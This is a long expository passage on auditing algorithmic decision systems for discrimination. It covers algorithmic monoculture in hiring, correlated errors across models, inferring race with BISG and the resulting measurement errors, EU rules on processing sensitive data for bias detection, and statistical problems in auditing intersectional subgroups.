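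*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured repeated rejection using records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers. The records came from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. Its models recommended 58% of applicants on average, and employers usually rejected the rest without a person considering them. About 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none, compared with about 3% if the decisions had been independent and made at the average rejection rate. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, compared with practically zero under the same assumption.

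The overlap has obvious reasons. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so one poor session could count against them at several employers, and employers also shared 42 of the models. To see whether any applicant would be rejected by every model, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52. But under a more realistic pattern of applications, people needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

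It is less certain how much of this repeated rejection is caused by employers sharing a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues note that in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, which covered 108 companies with no common vendor, rejections closely matched what would be expected if each company decided independently. But that experiment used fictitious résumés designed to be equally appealing, so no applicant was much weaker than the others. Real applicants differ, and employers will often reject the same weak ones even without sharing a tool. The pymetrics data contain no separate measure of ability, so they can't be used to determine how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

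The same records show how pooling data across employers can hide a racial disparity. Across all applications, the selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. When positions were examined separately, 10.6% failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and nearly 15% of applications. A vendor's tool can therefore pass on average but fail for many of its clients.

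*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of unknown ability by studying tasks with known answers. On one set of spoken digits, three commercial speech systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%. Improving a single system seldom corrected these shared failures. On average, both of the other systems had failed on only 10% of the cases it newly got right.

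They also compared two skin-cancer models with two dermatologists on 656 images. For the darkest skin tones, both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. For the lightest, they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did, but by a similar amount for every skin tone. Shared errors partly reflect hard cases, since the models' errors were almost independent on images that both dermatologists had classified correctly.

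### Does sharing a model exclude more people?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm, though sharing one changes which ten. Even when employers use independent algorithms, an applicant whom they all rank second may get no job if each employer has a different favourite. Sharing an algorithm also does not always make a whole group more likely to lose out, because that depends on how biased the available algorithms are. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm produces all the decisions.

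The arithmetic is right, so the 59% in the example shouldn't be read as an unemployment rate. Employers with vacancies would lower the cut-off or hire applicants further down the list. But the reply holds only when the number of places is fixed. Lenders can approve everyone above their cut-off, so if they all adopt one biased score, more people may go without credit.

Even in hiring, it matters whether the same people are rejected each time. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that they would be, since a decent algorithm responds to recent job performance and new credentials. But a rejected applicant has less chance to acquire either. In the car-industry experiment, missing one job made the next harder to get, and a shared tool that rewards experience would keep scoring people lower because of its own earlier rejections.

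Employers that buy different models may still make the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made models fail the same people, while building on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models from many developers. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another type of AI judge, and these persisted in vendors' higher-tier versions.

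Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 language models and 60 real résumés. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, although some of them may have been unsuited to the job. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. Variety among vendors therefore greatly reduces the share of applicants rejected by every firm, but much less than independent decisions would.

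Their simulation of a job market, in which each firm had one job to fill, supports part of Hedden and Raghavan's case. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because those the model favoured had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model and seven times as likely when firms chose at random, so sharing a model reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely.

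These experiments measured errors in general rather than errors linked to race or sex. The name tests by Gao and colleagues suggest that direct effects can also go in the same direction across models, since all the newer models with a significant racial gap favoured the same group. Nobody has yet shown how often this leads several real employers to reject the same people.

### Who is responsible for an inherited disparity?

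A developer might reasonably object to answering for disparities that began elsewhere, such as in schools or in hiring for first jobs. It often can't see those earlier decisions, and it can't correct for them without choosing a reference qualification, which people disagree about. If it corrects by adding points for one group, it discriminates directly against the other and may break the law.

The usual reply is that the system passes the disparity on, and the next decision-maker then treats the result as information about the applicant. The developer also chooses what to pass on. In the worked example, work history does not predict ability among the applicants, so the nine-point systemic gap exists only because the tool rewards work history. The developer of the health-care algorithm did not cause unequal access to doctors, but it chose to predict cost instead of illness. Changing such a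 label means measuring the right thing and does not require the developer to make up for past inequality.

The reply is weaker when earlier discrimination, such as worse training, has left some applicants less able to do the job. Changing the label will not remove that gap in skill, and a developer that ignored it would select people who perform worse. Schools and employers that provide training are better placed to act. Even then, a later decision can sometimes change an earlier one. Bohren and colleagues cite a study of French chess which found that women across the country played better after teams had to include a minimum number of women, presumably because clubs then had a reason to train them.

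Toups and colleagues point out that individual firms have little reason to act, because no single decision-maker is responsible when a person fails everywhere and most can't see what the others decided. A shared vendor is the exception. The pymetrics records covered the same applicants across employers, which no client could have managed alone, and correcting one model can fix it for every employer that uses it. The argument from impracticality is therefore weakest for the companies whose tools are most widely shared, and stronger for a small employer that buys such a tool, sees only its own applicants and can't change the model.

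## Auditing when the protected attribute is missing or inferred

Most of the outcome audits described so far used records of each person's race or nationality, which many organisations don't have. A lender that has never asked its customers their race can truthfully say that its model does not receive race as an input. But neither the lender nor its critics can easily check whether it approves Black and white applicants at similar rates.

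Data on protected attributes is missing partly because of rules against discrimination. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans about their race. This makes it harder for a loan officer to discriminate openly, but it doesn't stop a model from discriminating through proxies, and it deprives regulators of the data that would reveal such discrimination. Mortgages are an exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to collect and report applicants' race.

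Protected attributes may also be missing for practical and ethical reasons. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, report that American health plans and hospitals lack race data for most of their members and patients. Collecting the data is expensive, and people hesitate to give it because they fear discrimination. The fear is reasonable, since a list of customers by race or religion can leak or be used against the people on it. An organisation may also prefer not to have the data, because a plaintiff could use any disparity it measures as evidence.

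Paired tests avoid the problem, because the auditor invents the applicants, but outcome audits do not.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

American auditors often estimate race from a person's surname and address. Both correlate with race, which is also why a biased model can use them as proxies for it. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed in the late 2000s to study racial disparities in care. It uses census data on how common each surname is in each racial group and where members of each group live.

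BISG combines surname and neighbourhood data using Bayes' rule. For each group, it multiplies the probability that someone with the surname belongs to the group by the share of the whole group that lives in the person's neighbourhood. It then divides each product by the sum of the products.

Suppose there are only two groups, and 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White. The neighbourhood is home to 0.01% of all the country's Black residents and 0.002% of its White residents. The products are:

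Black: 0.60 × 0.0001 = 0.00006

White: 0.40 × 0.00002 = 0.000008

The probability that the person is Black is therefore 0.00006 ÷ 0.000068 = 88%.

The neighbourhood figures give the share of each racial group's national population that lives in a neighbourhood, not the neighbourhood's racial mix. If a country has five times as many White residents as Black ones, and a neighbourhood is half Black and half White, a Black resident of the country is five times as likely as a White one to live there. Living there is therefore strong evidence that someone is Black, even though only half the neighbourhood is. The surname figure already accounts for the national sizes of the groups, so using the neighbourhood's racial mix would count them twice.

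The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. This is often false, for instance when relatives who share a surname live near each other.

In 2013, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case against Ally Bank over the prices minority borrowers paid for car loans. Ally settled for $98 million. Republican staff of a House committee called the method junk science, and studies of mortgage data suggested that it overstated disparities. Even so, Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers and a New York insurance circular both contemplate using inferred race, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026).

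### How wrong labels distort a gap

To compare groups, an auditor can turn the probabilities into labels by assigning everyone to their most likely group. Some of the labels will be wrong. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, a gap of 10 points. Of the people the auditor labels B, 80% truly belong to B. Of those the auditor labels A, 10% belong to B. If the errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, the approval rates are:

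Labelled A: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%

Labelled B: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 50% = 52%

The gap shrinks to 7 points because each labelled group contains some members of the other. An auditor who knew the error rates could correct for this by dividing the 7 points by 0.7 (0.8 − 0.1).

Errors in the inferred attribute are usually related to the outcome, and the measured gap can then be much too large. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a rich and a poor neighbourhood. The rich one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everybody in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who knows only the applicants' addresses labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor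 one B, and finds a gap of 100 points. The auditor has mislabelled exactly the members of B who got loans and the members of A who did not.

Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights instead. Each applicant from the rich neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of a person from A and 0.3 of a person from B. The table compares the two methods for four lenders. The first two lenders come from the paper, and the other two differ from the second only in their approval rates. Gaps are in percentage points in favour of group A.

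| Approval rates, rich and poor neighbourhood | True gap | Gap from labels | Gap from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups 100% and 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| A: 70% and 20%; B: 80% and 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| A: 70% and 20%; B: 90% and 40% | 0 | 42 | 16.8 |
| A: 80% and 30%; B: 70% and 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

For the third lender, both methods show a gap where none exists. Weighting gives the right answer only for the first lender, who treats neighbours alike whatever their group. It can't detect different treatment of neighbours, because it assigns everyone in a neighbourhood the same mixture of groups. It therefore understates the gap for the fourth lender, who favours A over B within each neighbourhood and is the one an auditor would most want to catch.

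Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, comparing inferred race with the race applicants had reported. The public records omit surnames, so the researchers inferred race from the applicant's census tract alone. Labels overstated the gap in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weights understated it. Most applicants were in tracts where white applicants had higher approval rates than Black or Hispanic applicants, as with the fourth lender.

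When the researchers raised the probability threshold for assigning a race label from 50% to 90%, they overstated the disparity even more. The share of applications without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the Black applicants who still had a label lived in the most segregated tracts, where incomes and approval rates were lower. An auditor who labels only people whose race is nearly certain can therefore get a worse estimate of the disparity.

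The two estimates cannot safely be treated as upper and lower limits on the true gap. The true gap fell between them in this case, but both methods overestimate it for the second and third lenders in the table. Full BISG, which adds surnames, would probably produce smaller errors.

A model gives identical results to applicants with identical inputs, which loan officers may not do. So an auditor who predicted race from all of the model's inputs, and not just from addresses, could use weights without the error in the last three rows. But that requires data that link race to every input, and a census rarely includes credit histories.

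Labels also make an estimate look more certain than it is. In the main simulation in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026), assigning everyone to their most likely group produced a confidence interval that was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value only 1% of the time. Kurbucz also cites a 2025 study in which a commercial voter file undercounted Black voters in North Carolina by 28.2 points. The researchers attributed 11.9 of those points to the labelling alone. Kurbucz would instead put the group probabilities directly into the regression. This recovers the true effect if the probabilities are accurate and if surname and address are related to the outcome only through race and the factors the auditor controls for. If a lender's model uses postcodes, the auditor would therefore have to control for postcode.

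### A test on car insurance prices

Regulators and companies often use regression to estimate the gap between groups after allowing for factors such as age. Xin and colleagues tested how replacing reported race with inferred race affects that estimate. They used the public voter file, which records race, for 1.85 million registered voters in 100 North Carolina postcodes. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode who had a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. They then inferred each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names.

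The table shows how much more each group would pay than white voters, in dollars a month, without controls. The middle column shows the gap that the wrong labels would produce if their only effect were to mix the groups, as in the example where a 10-point gap became 7.

| Group | Reported race | Inferred race, mixing only | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
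| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

For Black voters, mixing alone would have cut the gap by more than a third, but the inferred gap was 29% larger than the true one. Both the errors and the premiums depended on where people lived. Black voters in mostly white areas were more likely to be labeled white, and white voters in mostly Black areas were more likely to be labeled Black. After controlling for age, sex and the postcode's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74). For Asian and Hispanic voters, the inferred and reported gaps were nearly equal after the same controls.

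The experiment's design makes this problem unusually severe, because postcode, age and sex determine the whole premium in these data and postcode also helps determine the inferred race. Real premiums also depend on driving records and credit, so an audit of a real insurer could have a smaller error or one in the other direction. The experiment still shows that an auditor can't assume errors in inferred race only make a disparity look smaller.

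Xin and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, which can mislead because it is the share of people labelled Black who were Black. Of the 433,825 voters who had reported that they were Black, the method labelled only 65% as Black and 32% as white. An insurer that quoted the 73.9% figure would give the impression that it had identified about three-quarters of its Black customers.

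### Reporting a range instead of a single figure

Kallus and colleagues think auditors should stop presenting a single estimate of the racial gap in decisions, because an auditor usually has two separate datasets that are compatible with many different gaps. In lending, for example, the lender's records contain decisions and the census contains race, but the two have only surnames and addresses in common.

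The second lender in the earlier table shows how to find the range. In the rich neighbourhood, it approved 73 of the 100 applicants. The auditor knows from the census that 30 of the 100 belong to group B, but not how many of those 30 got loans. It must be at least three, because the lender refused only 27 people, and it could be all 30. In the poor neighbourhood, the lender approved 27 applicants, and any number of them could belong to B. The lender therefore approved between 3 and 57 of the 100 applicants from B. It approved 100 people in total, so between 43 and 97 of them were from A. The gap in approval rates could be anything from 94 points in favour of A to 14 points in favour of B.

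The true gap of 10 points lies inside this range, but so does zero, so the auditor can't tell which group did better. More applications would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from the missing link between race and decisions, not from chance. Better proxies would narrow it. If 95 of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood belonged to A and 95 of those in the poor neighbourhood to B, the same numbers of approvals would give a range of 36 to 56 points. The range also narrows when people with the same proxies mostly get the same decision. For the first lender, who approved one whole neighbourhood and refused the other, the range shrinks to the true gap of 40 points.

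Kallus and colleagues applied this approach to 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. The resulting ranges were wide, and all contained both the true gap and zero. Adding income to county hardly narrowed them.

The method was more informative for an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The proxies included genetic variants related to both ancestry and the right dose. Among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm recommended it less often for Asian patients than for others, and this held for every value in the range. The comparison between Black and white patients remained unclear.

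When race is missing, an auditor can defend a weighted estimate if there is good reason to think that people with the same proxies get the same treatment. Kurbucz's method also gives a single estimate under assumptions that an auditor can state. Kallus and colleagues therefore go a little too far in calling any single estimate "fundamentally spurious" when race is missing. But these estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, and a regulator who wants to fine a bank should be able to say what happens to the estimate without them.

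Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, extend the idea to other combinations of data. In their example, a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and a census reports occupation by ethnicity, so occupation links the two sources. A computer generates thousands of possible relationships between savings, occupation and ethnicity that are consistent with both sources. The auditor applies the bank's model to each and records the resulting gap.

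In 25,000 simulated cases, the range always contained the true gap in approval rates, but it was 57 points wide on average. Ramineni and colleagues also recommend averaging all the possible gaps to get a single estimate. Across the simulations, these estimates were only 0.2 points too low on average, mostly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In individual cases, the error had a standard deviation of 15 points, which is too large for an audit of one bank.

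The ranges can still be enough to reach a conclusion. In a test on census income data, every possible ratio of women's to men's rates of favourable predictions was below 0.8, so an auditor could have concluded, without knowing anyone's sex, that the model failed the four-fifths rule. But the researchers tested the ranges with only three binary variables, and the number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method is not yet ready for a realistic credit model.

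### Asking people, and keeping the answers from the company

An alternative to inferring people's race is to ask them. According to Chen and colleagues, an exception to the American restrictions let lenders invite applicants to disclose their race voluntarily. The lender had to explain that the answer would not affect the application and would be used only to check compliance.

A survey can use a sample of people. With 400 answers from each of two groups, the margin of error on a gap in approval rates is about 7 points. The bigger problem is that people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 of 1,000 from group B. Half of the approved and half of the refused applicants in group A answer the survey. In group B, people with weak applications are more worried about discrimination, so 60% of the approved applicants answer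 but only 40% of the refused ones do. The survey then contains 300 approved and 200 refused applicants from each group, so both groups have an approval rate of 60% in the survey and the 10-point gap doesn't appear.

A small survey may be most useful for checking inferred labels. If a few thousand customers report their race, an auditor can compare their answers with the labels and measure how the errors relate to the outcome. The results depend on who answers, but the auditor can at least check whether respondents resemble other customers in income, address and decisions received.

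People may be more willing to answer demographic questions if the company never sees their answers. Xin and colleagues cite British government work on data intermediaries, which are trusted third parties that hold demographic data. An intermediary could receive the company's decisions labelled with code numbers instead of names, match them to its own records of race and return only the approval rate for each group.

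Encryption can remove the need for anyone to hold the list. Suppose two independent organisations want to count how many approved applicants belong to group B. Each approved applicant's answer is 1 for yes or 0 for no. An applicant who belongs to B picks a random number, say 58, and sends it to the first organisation and 1 − 58 = −57 to the second. If applicants draw their numbers from a large enough range, neither organisation learns anything useful from the individual numbers it receives. Each organisation publishes the sum of the numbers it received, and the two sums add up to the number of approved applicants from B.

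This works only if the two organisations do not pool their numbers. Even then, a total can expose someone if a group has only one or two members. Encryption also does not help when people refuse to answer. Ramineni and colleagues note that access to data through third parties remains difficult in practice, and most companies still have to choose between inferring race and not measuring it.

### Sensitive data under European law

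The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats data about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European company can usually audit for sex discrimination more easily than for racial discrimination.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally contained an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. Providers are the companies that develop or market systems, and high-risk uses include hiring and credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Article 4a also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, as well as AI systems and models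 that are not high-risk. The regulation's preamble explains that deployers can cause bias too, and that lower-risk systems can do serious harm, for example when a scoring tool for permits or licences keeps certain groups from getting public services.

The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For the newly covered organisations, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. All of them must meet six conditions:

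- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
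- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Whether a company meets the condition on other data may depend on the kind of bias it is looking for. A company looking for a direct effect can often use a paired test, so it would struggle to show that it needs anyone's real ethnicity. One looking for systemic bias has a much better case because it needs an outcome audit. A company might also have to explain why it could not infer ethnicity from names. It would have good reason to cite the errors in the North Carolina data. Inferring someone's ethnicity may also raise the same privacy questions as recording it.

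The ban on access by other parties protects people but makes independent audits harder. An outside auditor could still design the tests and receive totals, as the journalists did in Amsterdam, but would have to trust the company to run the tests correctly. The article does not specify whether a contractor working on the company's instructions counts as another party. If contractors do count, a trusted intermediary could not receive the data from the company, although people might still give the intermediary their answers directly.

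Deleting the data also conflicts with the need to check for bias more than once, which Amsterdam's pilot demonstrated. A company that deletes its data after correcting a bias will have to collect it again to find out whether the correction lasted, and nobody will be able to repeat the original audit.

### Objections to collecting the data

Data protection authorities worry that an exception for audits could become a general licence to collect sensitive data. In January 2026, the two EU data protection bodies issued a joint opinion on the proposal that became this law. National Law Review reports that they wanted the processing to remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final text includes the words "strictly necessary" and applies the same six conditions to everyone. Whether that is enough depends on enforcement, because the company makes the first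 judgement about what is necessary.

A more basic objection is that the data could enable the discrimination they are meant to reveal. An employer with a file of applicants' ethnicities could use it to reject them, and a later owner or government could use it for something worse. The usual reply is that leaving race out of the records does little to stop a company that wants to discriminate, because it already has names and addresses and can run BISG as easily as an auditor can. This reply is good for race in the United States, where the census provides the necessary tables, but much weaker for sexual orientation or disability. A name and address hardly reveal those attributes, so an employer would learn something from a leaked list that it could not otherwise have known.

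Inferring people's race can be objectionable because it classifies them without asking. Using probabilities and publishing only totals reduces the harm, since nobody receives a label and no decision about an individual depends on one, but it still doesn't let people decide whether an organisation classifies them at all. However, if the people most afraid of discrimination are the least likely to answer, an audit that relies on consent will tend to miss the groups it was meant to protect.

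Article 4a permits companies to look for bias but does not require it. It states that the extension to deployers and lower-risk systems creates no obligation to detect or correct bias, and the corresponding duties for providers of high-risk systems do not start to apply until December 2027. A company that suspects a problem may decide that collecting the data is riskier than not knowing. Companies that do look still need applicants to provide the data. Disability and sexual orientation can't be inferred from census surname tables, so an auditor who can't ask people will usually have to leave those groups out.

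## How the choice of groups limits an audit

Even with an accurate record of everyone's race, sex and age, an auditor has to decide which groups to compare. Errors in inferred race make this harder because they make every group that depends on race less accurate.

### Combinations of attributes

Suppose 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men apply to the warehouse company. It interviews 50 people from each group except Black women, of whom it interviews 32. The impact ratios are:

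Black applicants: 41% ÷ 50% = 0.82

Women: 41% ÷ 50% = 0.82

Black women: 32% ÷ 50% = 0.64

The company passes the four-fifths rule by race and by sex, and fails it only when the auditor considers both together.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described this problem in 1989 and called it intersectionality. One of her examples was a 1976 case in which Black women sued General Motors over layoffs based on seniority. The women had little seniority because the company had hired no Black women before 1964. The court found no sex discrimination, because General Motors had employed white women before then, and it did not let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in a single claim.

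*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known AI audit of combinations of groups. The researchers tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets were of little use, since one built for the US government included only about 22 darker-skinned women among its 500 people. They therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No product mislabelled more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but IBM's mislabelled 34.7% of darker-skinned women, the highest rate of the three. It mislabelled 20.3% of all women and 22.4% of all darker-skinned people, so separate checks by sex and skin type would have found a problem but made it look much smaller.

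Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies it covered had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates as high as 31% for the same group. This suggests that publicly naming companies can make them act. But nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too. The second audit also reused the same photographs, so some of the gains may not carry over to other faces.

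The worst-treated combination of race and gender is sometimes Black men rather than Black women. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes an experiment by An and colleagues in which several language models scored female job candidates higher but Black men lower. If a model raises Black women's scores by as much as it lowers Black men's, a comparison by race alone shows no gap.

### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

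Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts the subgroups that a European audit might need. Excluding age, three attributes with two values each, one with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups.

In 2018 the computer scientist Michael Kearns and his colleagues proposed searching for the worst-treated subgroup instead. They called the problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In an extreme case, an employer interviews every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. If equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply, the employer interviews half of each race and half of each sex, so the impact ratios for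 race and sex are both 1.

Kearns and his colleagues' method trains a second model to predict the system's decisions from protected attributes alone. If immigrant women over 50 have an unusually low selection rate, the second model can learn this even if no one listed them as a group. The developer then corrects the system and repeats the search until no large disparity remains. Kearns and his colleagues proved that finding the subgroup with the largest disparity can take an impractical amount of computation, but ordinary machine-learning methods often find subgroups with large disparities.

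The search ranks subgroups by a score, which is the size of the disparity multiplied by the subgroup's share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this leaves very small groups unprotected. If the auditor tolerates scores up to 0.01, a system could reject everyone in a group that makes up 0.9% of applicants, accept everyone else, and still pass with a score of about 0.009. The weighting also discourages data collection. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a disparity of 70 percentage points gives a score of 0.007, and the system passes. If the auditor then finds more members of the group and its share rises to 2%, the same disparity gives a score of 0.014, and the system fails.

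The objection is fair, but Kearns and his colleagues weighted disparities by group size because a large disparity in a tiny group is often due to chance in who applied.

### Too few people in each subgroup

If a subgroup has ten applicants and five are selected, the 95% margin of error on its selection rate is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10) = 0.31,

or 31 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. With 1,000 applicants the margin would be three points.

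Suppose an auditor checks 50 such subgroups and the system selects everyone with the same 50% probability. There is a 94% chance that at least one subgroup has two or fewer successful applicants, and the same chance that at least one has eight or more. The lowest selection rate will therefore usually be a quarter of the highest or less, even though the system treats everyone alike. This is a problem for any audit that reports only the gap between the best- and worst-treated subgroups. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) proposed this type of measure.

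Auditors usually limit false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from each test when they run more tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% standard by the number of tests, giving 0.1% for 50 subgroups. But if the system rejected all ten members of a subgroup, a result at least that extreme would have a 0.2% probability of occurring by chance, so even total exclusion would not meet the standard. A less strict correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups that the auditor reports. It detects more of the mistreated subgroups when there are many, but helps little when there is only one.

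A low selection rate makes discrimination against a small subgroup harder to detect, even with a single test. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how many people an auditor needs in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a system rejects half of all applicants, a subgroup of ten needs at least nine rejections for the result to be statistically significant. If it rejects 90%, which is common in hiring, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. If an employer with that rejection rate turned down all 34 Black women who applied for a job, an auditor could not rule out chance from those figures alone.

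Ferrara and colleagues use an ordinary significance test for large groups and a simulation suited to small counts for small ones. They trained models on 20 random splits of the COMPAS records. For one small subgroup, a fixed limit of ten percentage points on disparity indicated bias in about half of the splits, depending on who was in the test data, while their own test consistently found too little evidence to conclude there was bias. For a large group in census income data, the fixed limit missed a disparity that chance could not plausibly explain.

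Pooling can partly compensate for small subgroups. The auditor assumes that subgroups resemble one another and moves each estimate towards the average, with the smallest subgroups moving furthest. If two of ten older Black women are selected and the overall rate is 50%, an auditor might add 20 imaginary applicants selected at the overall rate, which gives (2 + 10) ÷ (10 + 20) = 40%. This estimate is less sensitive to chance than the original 20%. But if the system treats older Black women differently from everyone else, pooling hides the difference. Combining records from several employers makes the subgroups larger without adding imaginary applicants, but the pymetrics records showed that this can conceal disparities at particular employers.

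Paired tests avoid the shortage, since the auditor invents the applicants, but only for direct effects.

When an outcome audit is inconclusive, someone has to decide whether to presume that the system is fair. Himmelreich and colleagues compare two rules. An optimist treats a system as fair until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist treats it as unfair until the data show that it works well enough for every group. If the required accuracy is 80% and a subgroup has ten members, then by their formula the optimist would pass a system that was right about only six of them, while the pessimist would not pass one that was right about nine. The optimist's rule rewards developers for having little data on minorities. The pessimist's rule gives them a reason to collect more, but with 2,592 subgroups hardly any system could pass it. A regulator could reasonably apply the pessimist's rule to a short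 list of groups with a known history of discrimination, and run a search for other groups that the system may treat unfairly.

### Categories that hide differences

A single category can also contain people whom a system treats very differently. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 59% of Asian applicants. If 800 of its 1,000 Asian applicants have Indian backgrounds and 200 are Hmong, the lender could be approving 65% of the Indian applicants and only 35% of the Hmong applicants. An auditor who knew only that the applicants were Asian would find almost no disparity.

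Categories made for one country may not suit another. American racial categories do not record caste, but surnames often indicate it, and a model could respond to those surnames. Seattle banned caste discrimination in 2023, but an auditor there who relied on census categories would put a Dalit applicant and a Brahmin applicant in the same group. Himmelreich and colleagues give European examples, such as Roma people looking for housing in Hungary and people of Maghrebi origin looking for work in France.

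Buolamwini and Gebru avoided racial labels because these differ between countries and change over time, and because people who identify as Black in the United States have a wide range of skin tones. They instead used a six-point scale of skin types from dermatology, which suited a test of image software. They acknowledge that the scale is coarse for darker skin, since three of its six types cover people usually seen as white.

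Auditors may also have to choose between the race people report and the race others perceive. For direct effects, perceived race is usually more relevant, because a model that reads names can respond only to what a name suggests. Suppose a model takes ten points off applicants whose names it associates with Black people, and a fifth of Black applicants have names it associates with white people. An audit based on self-reported race would find an average penalty of eight points if the model misread nobody else. For systemic bias, self-reported race is often the better guide, because segregation and unequal schooling can affect people's records whatever their names suggest.

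An audit cannot measure errors for a group that its categories leave out. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) summarises a 2019 study by Scheuerman and colleagues of commercial services that classify gender from photographs. The services correctly labelled 95% to 100% of the photographs tagged "woman", but could not correctly label any non-binary person, because they did not recognise non-binary genders. *Gender Shades* used the same labels as the companies it audited, "male" and "female", and assigned them from names, titles and appearance, so it could not measure errors for non-binary people.

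### Groups the law does not list

Most discrimination law protects a list of attributes, and audits tend to follow the list. American lending law, for example, protects people whose income comes from public assistance, but not poor people in general. A model could therefore disadvantage poor applicants and still pass the usual tests, unless poverty correlated with race or another listed attribute.

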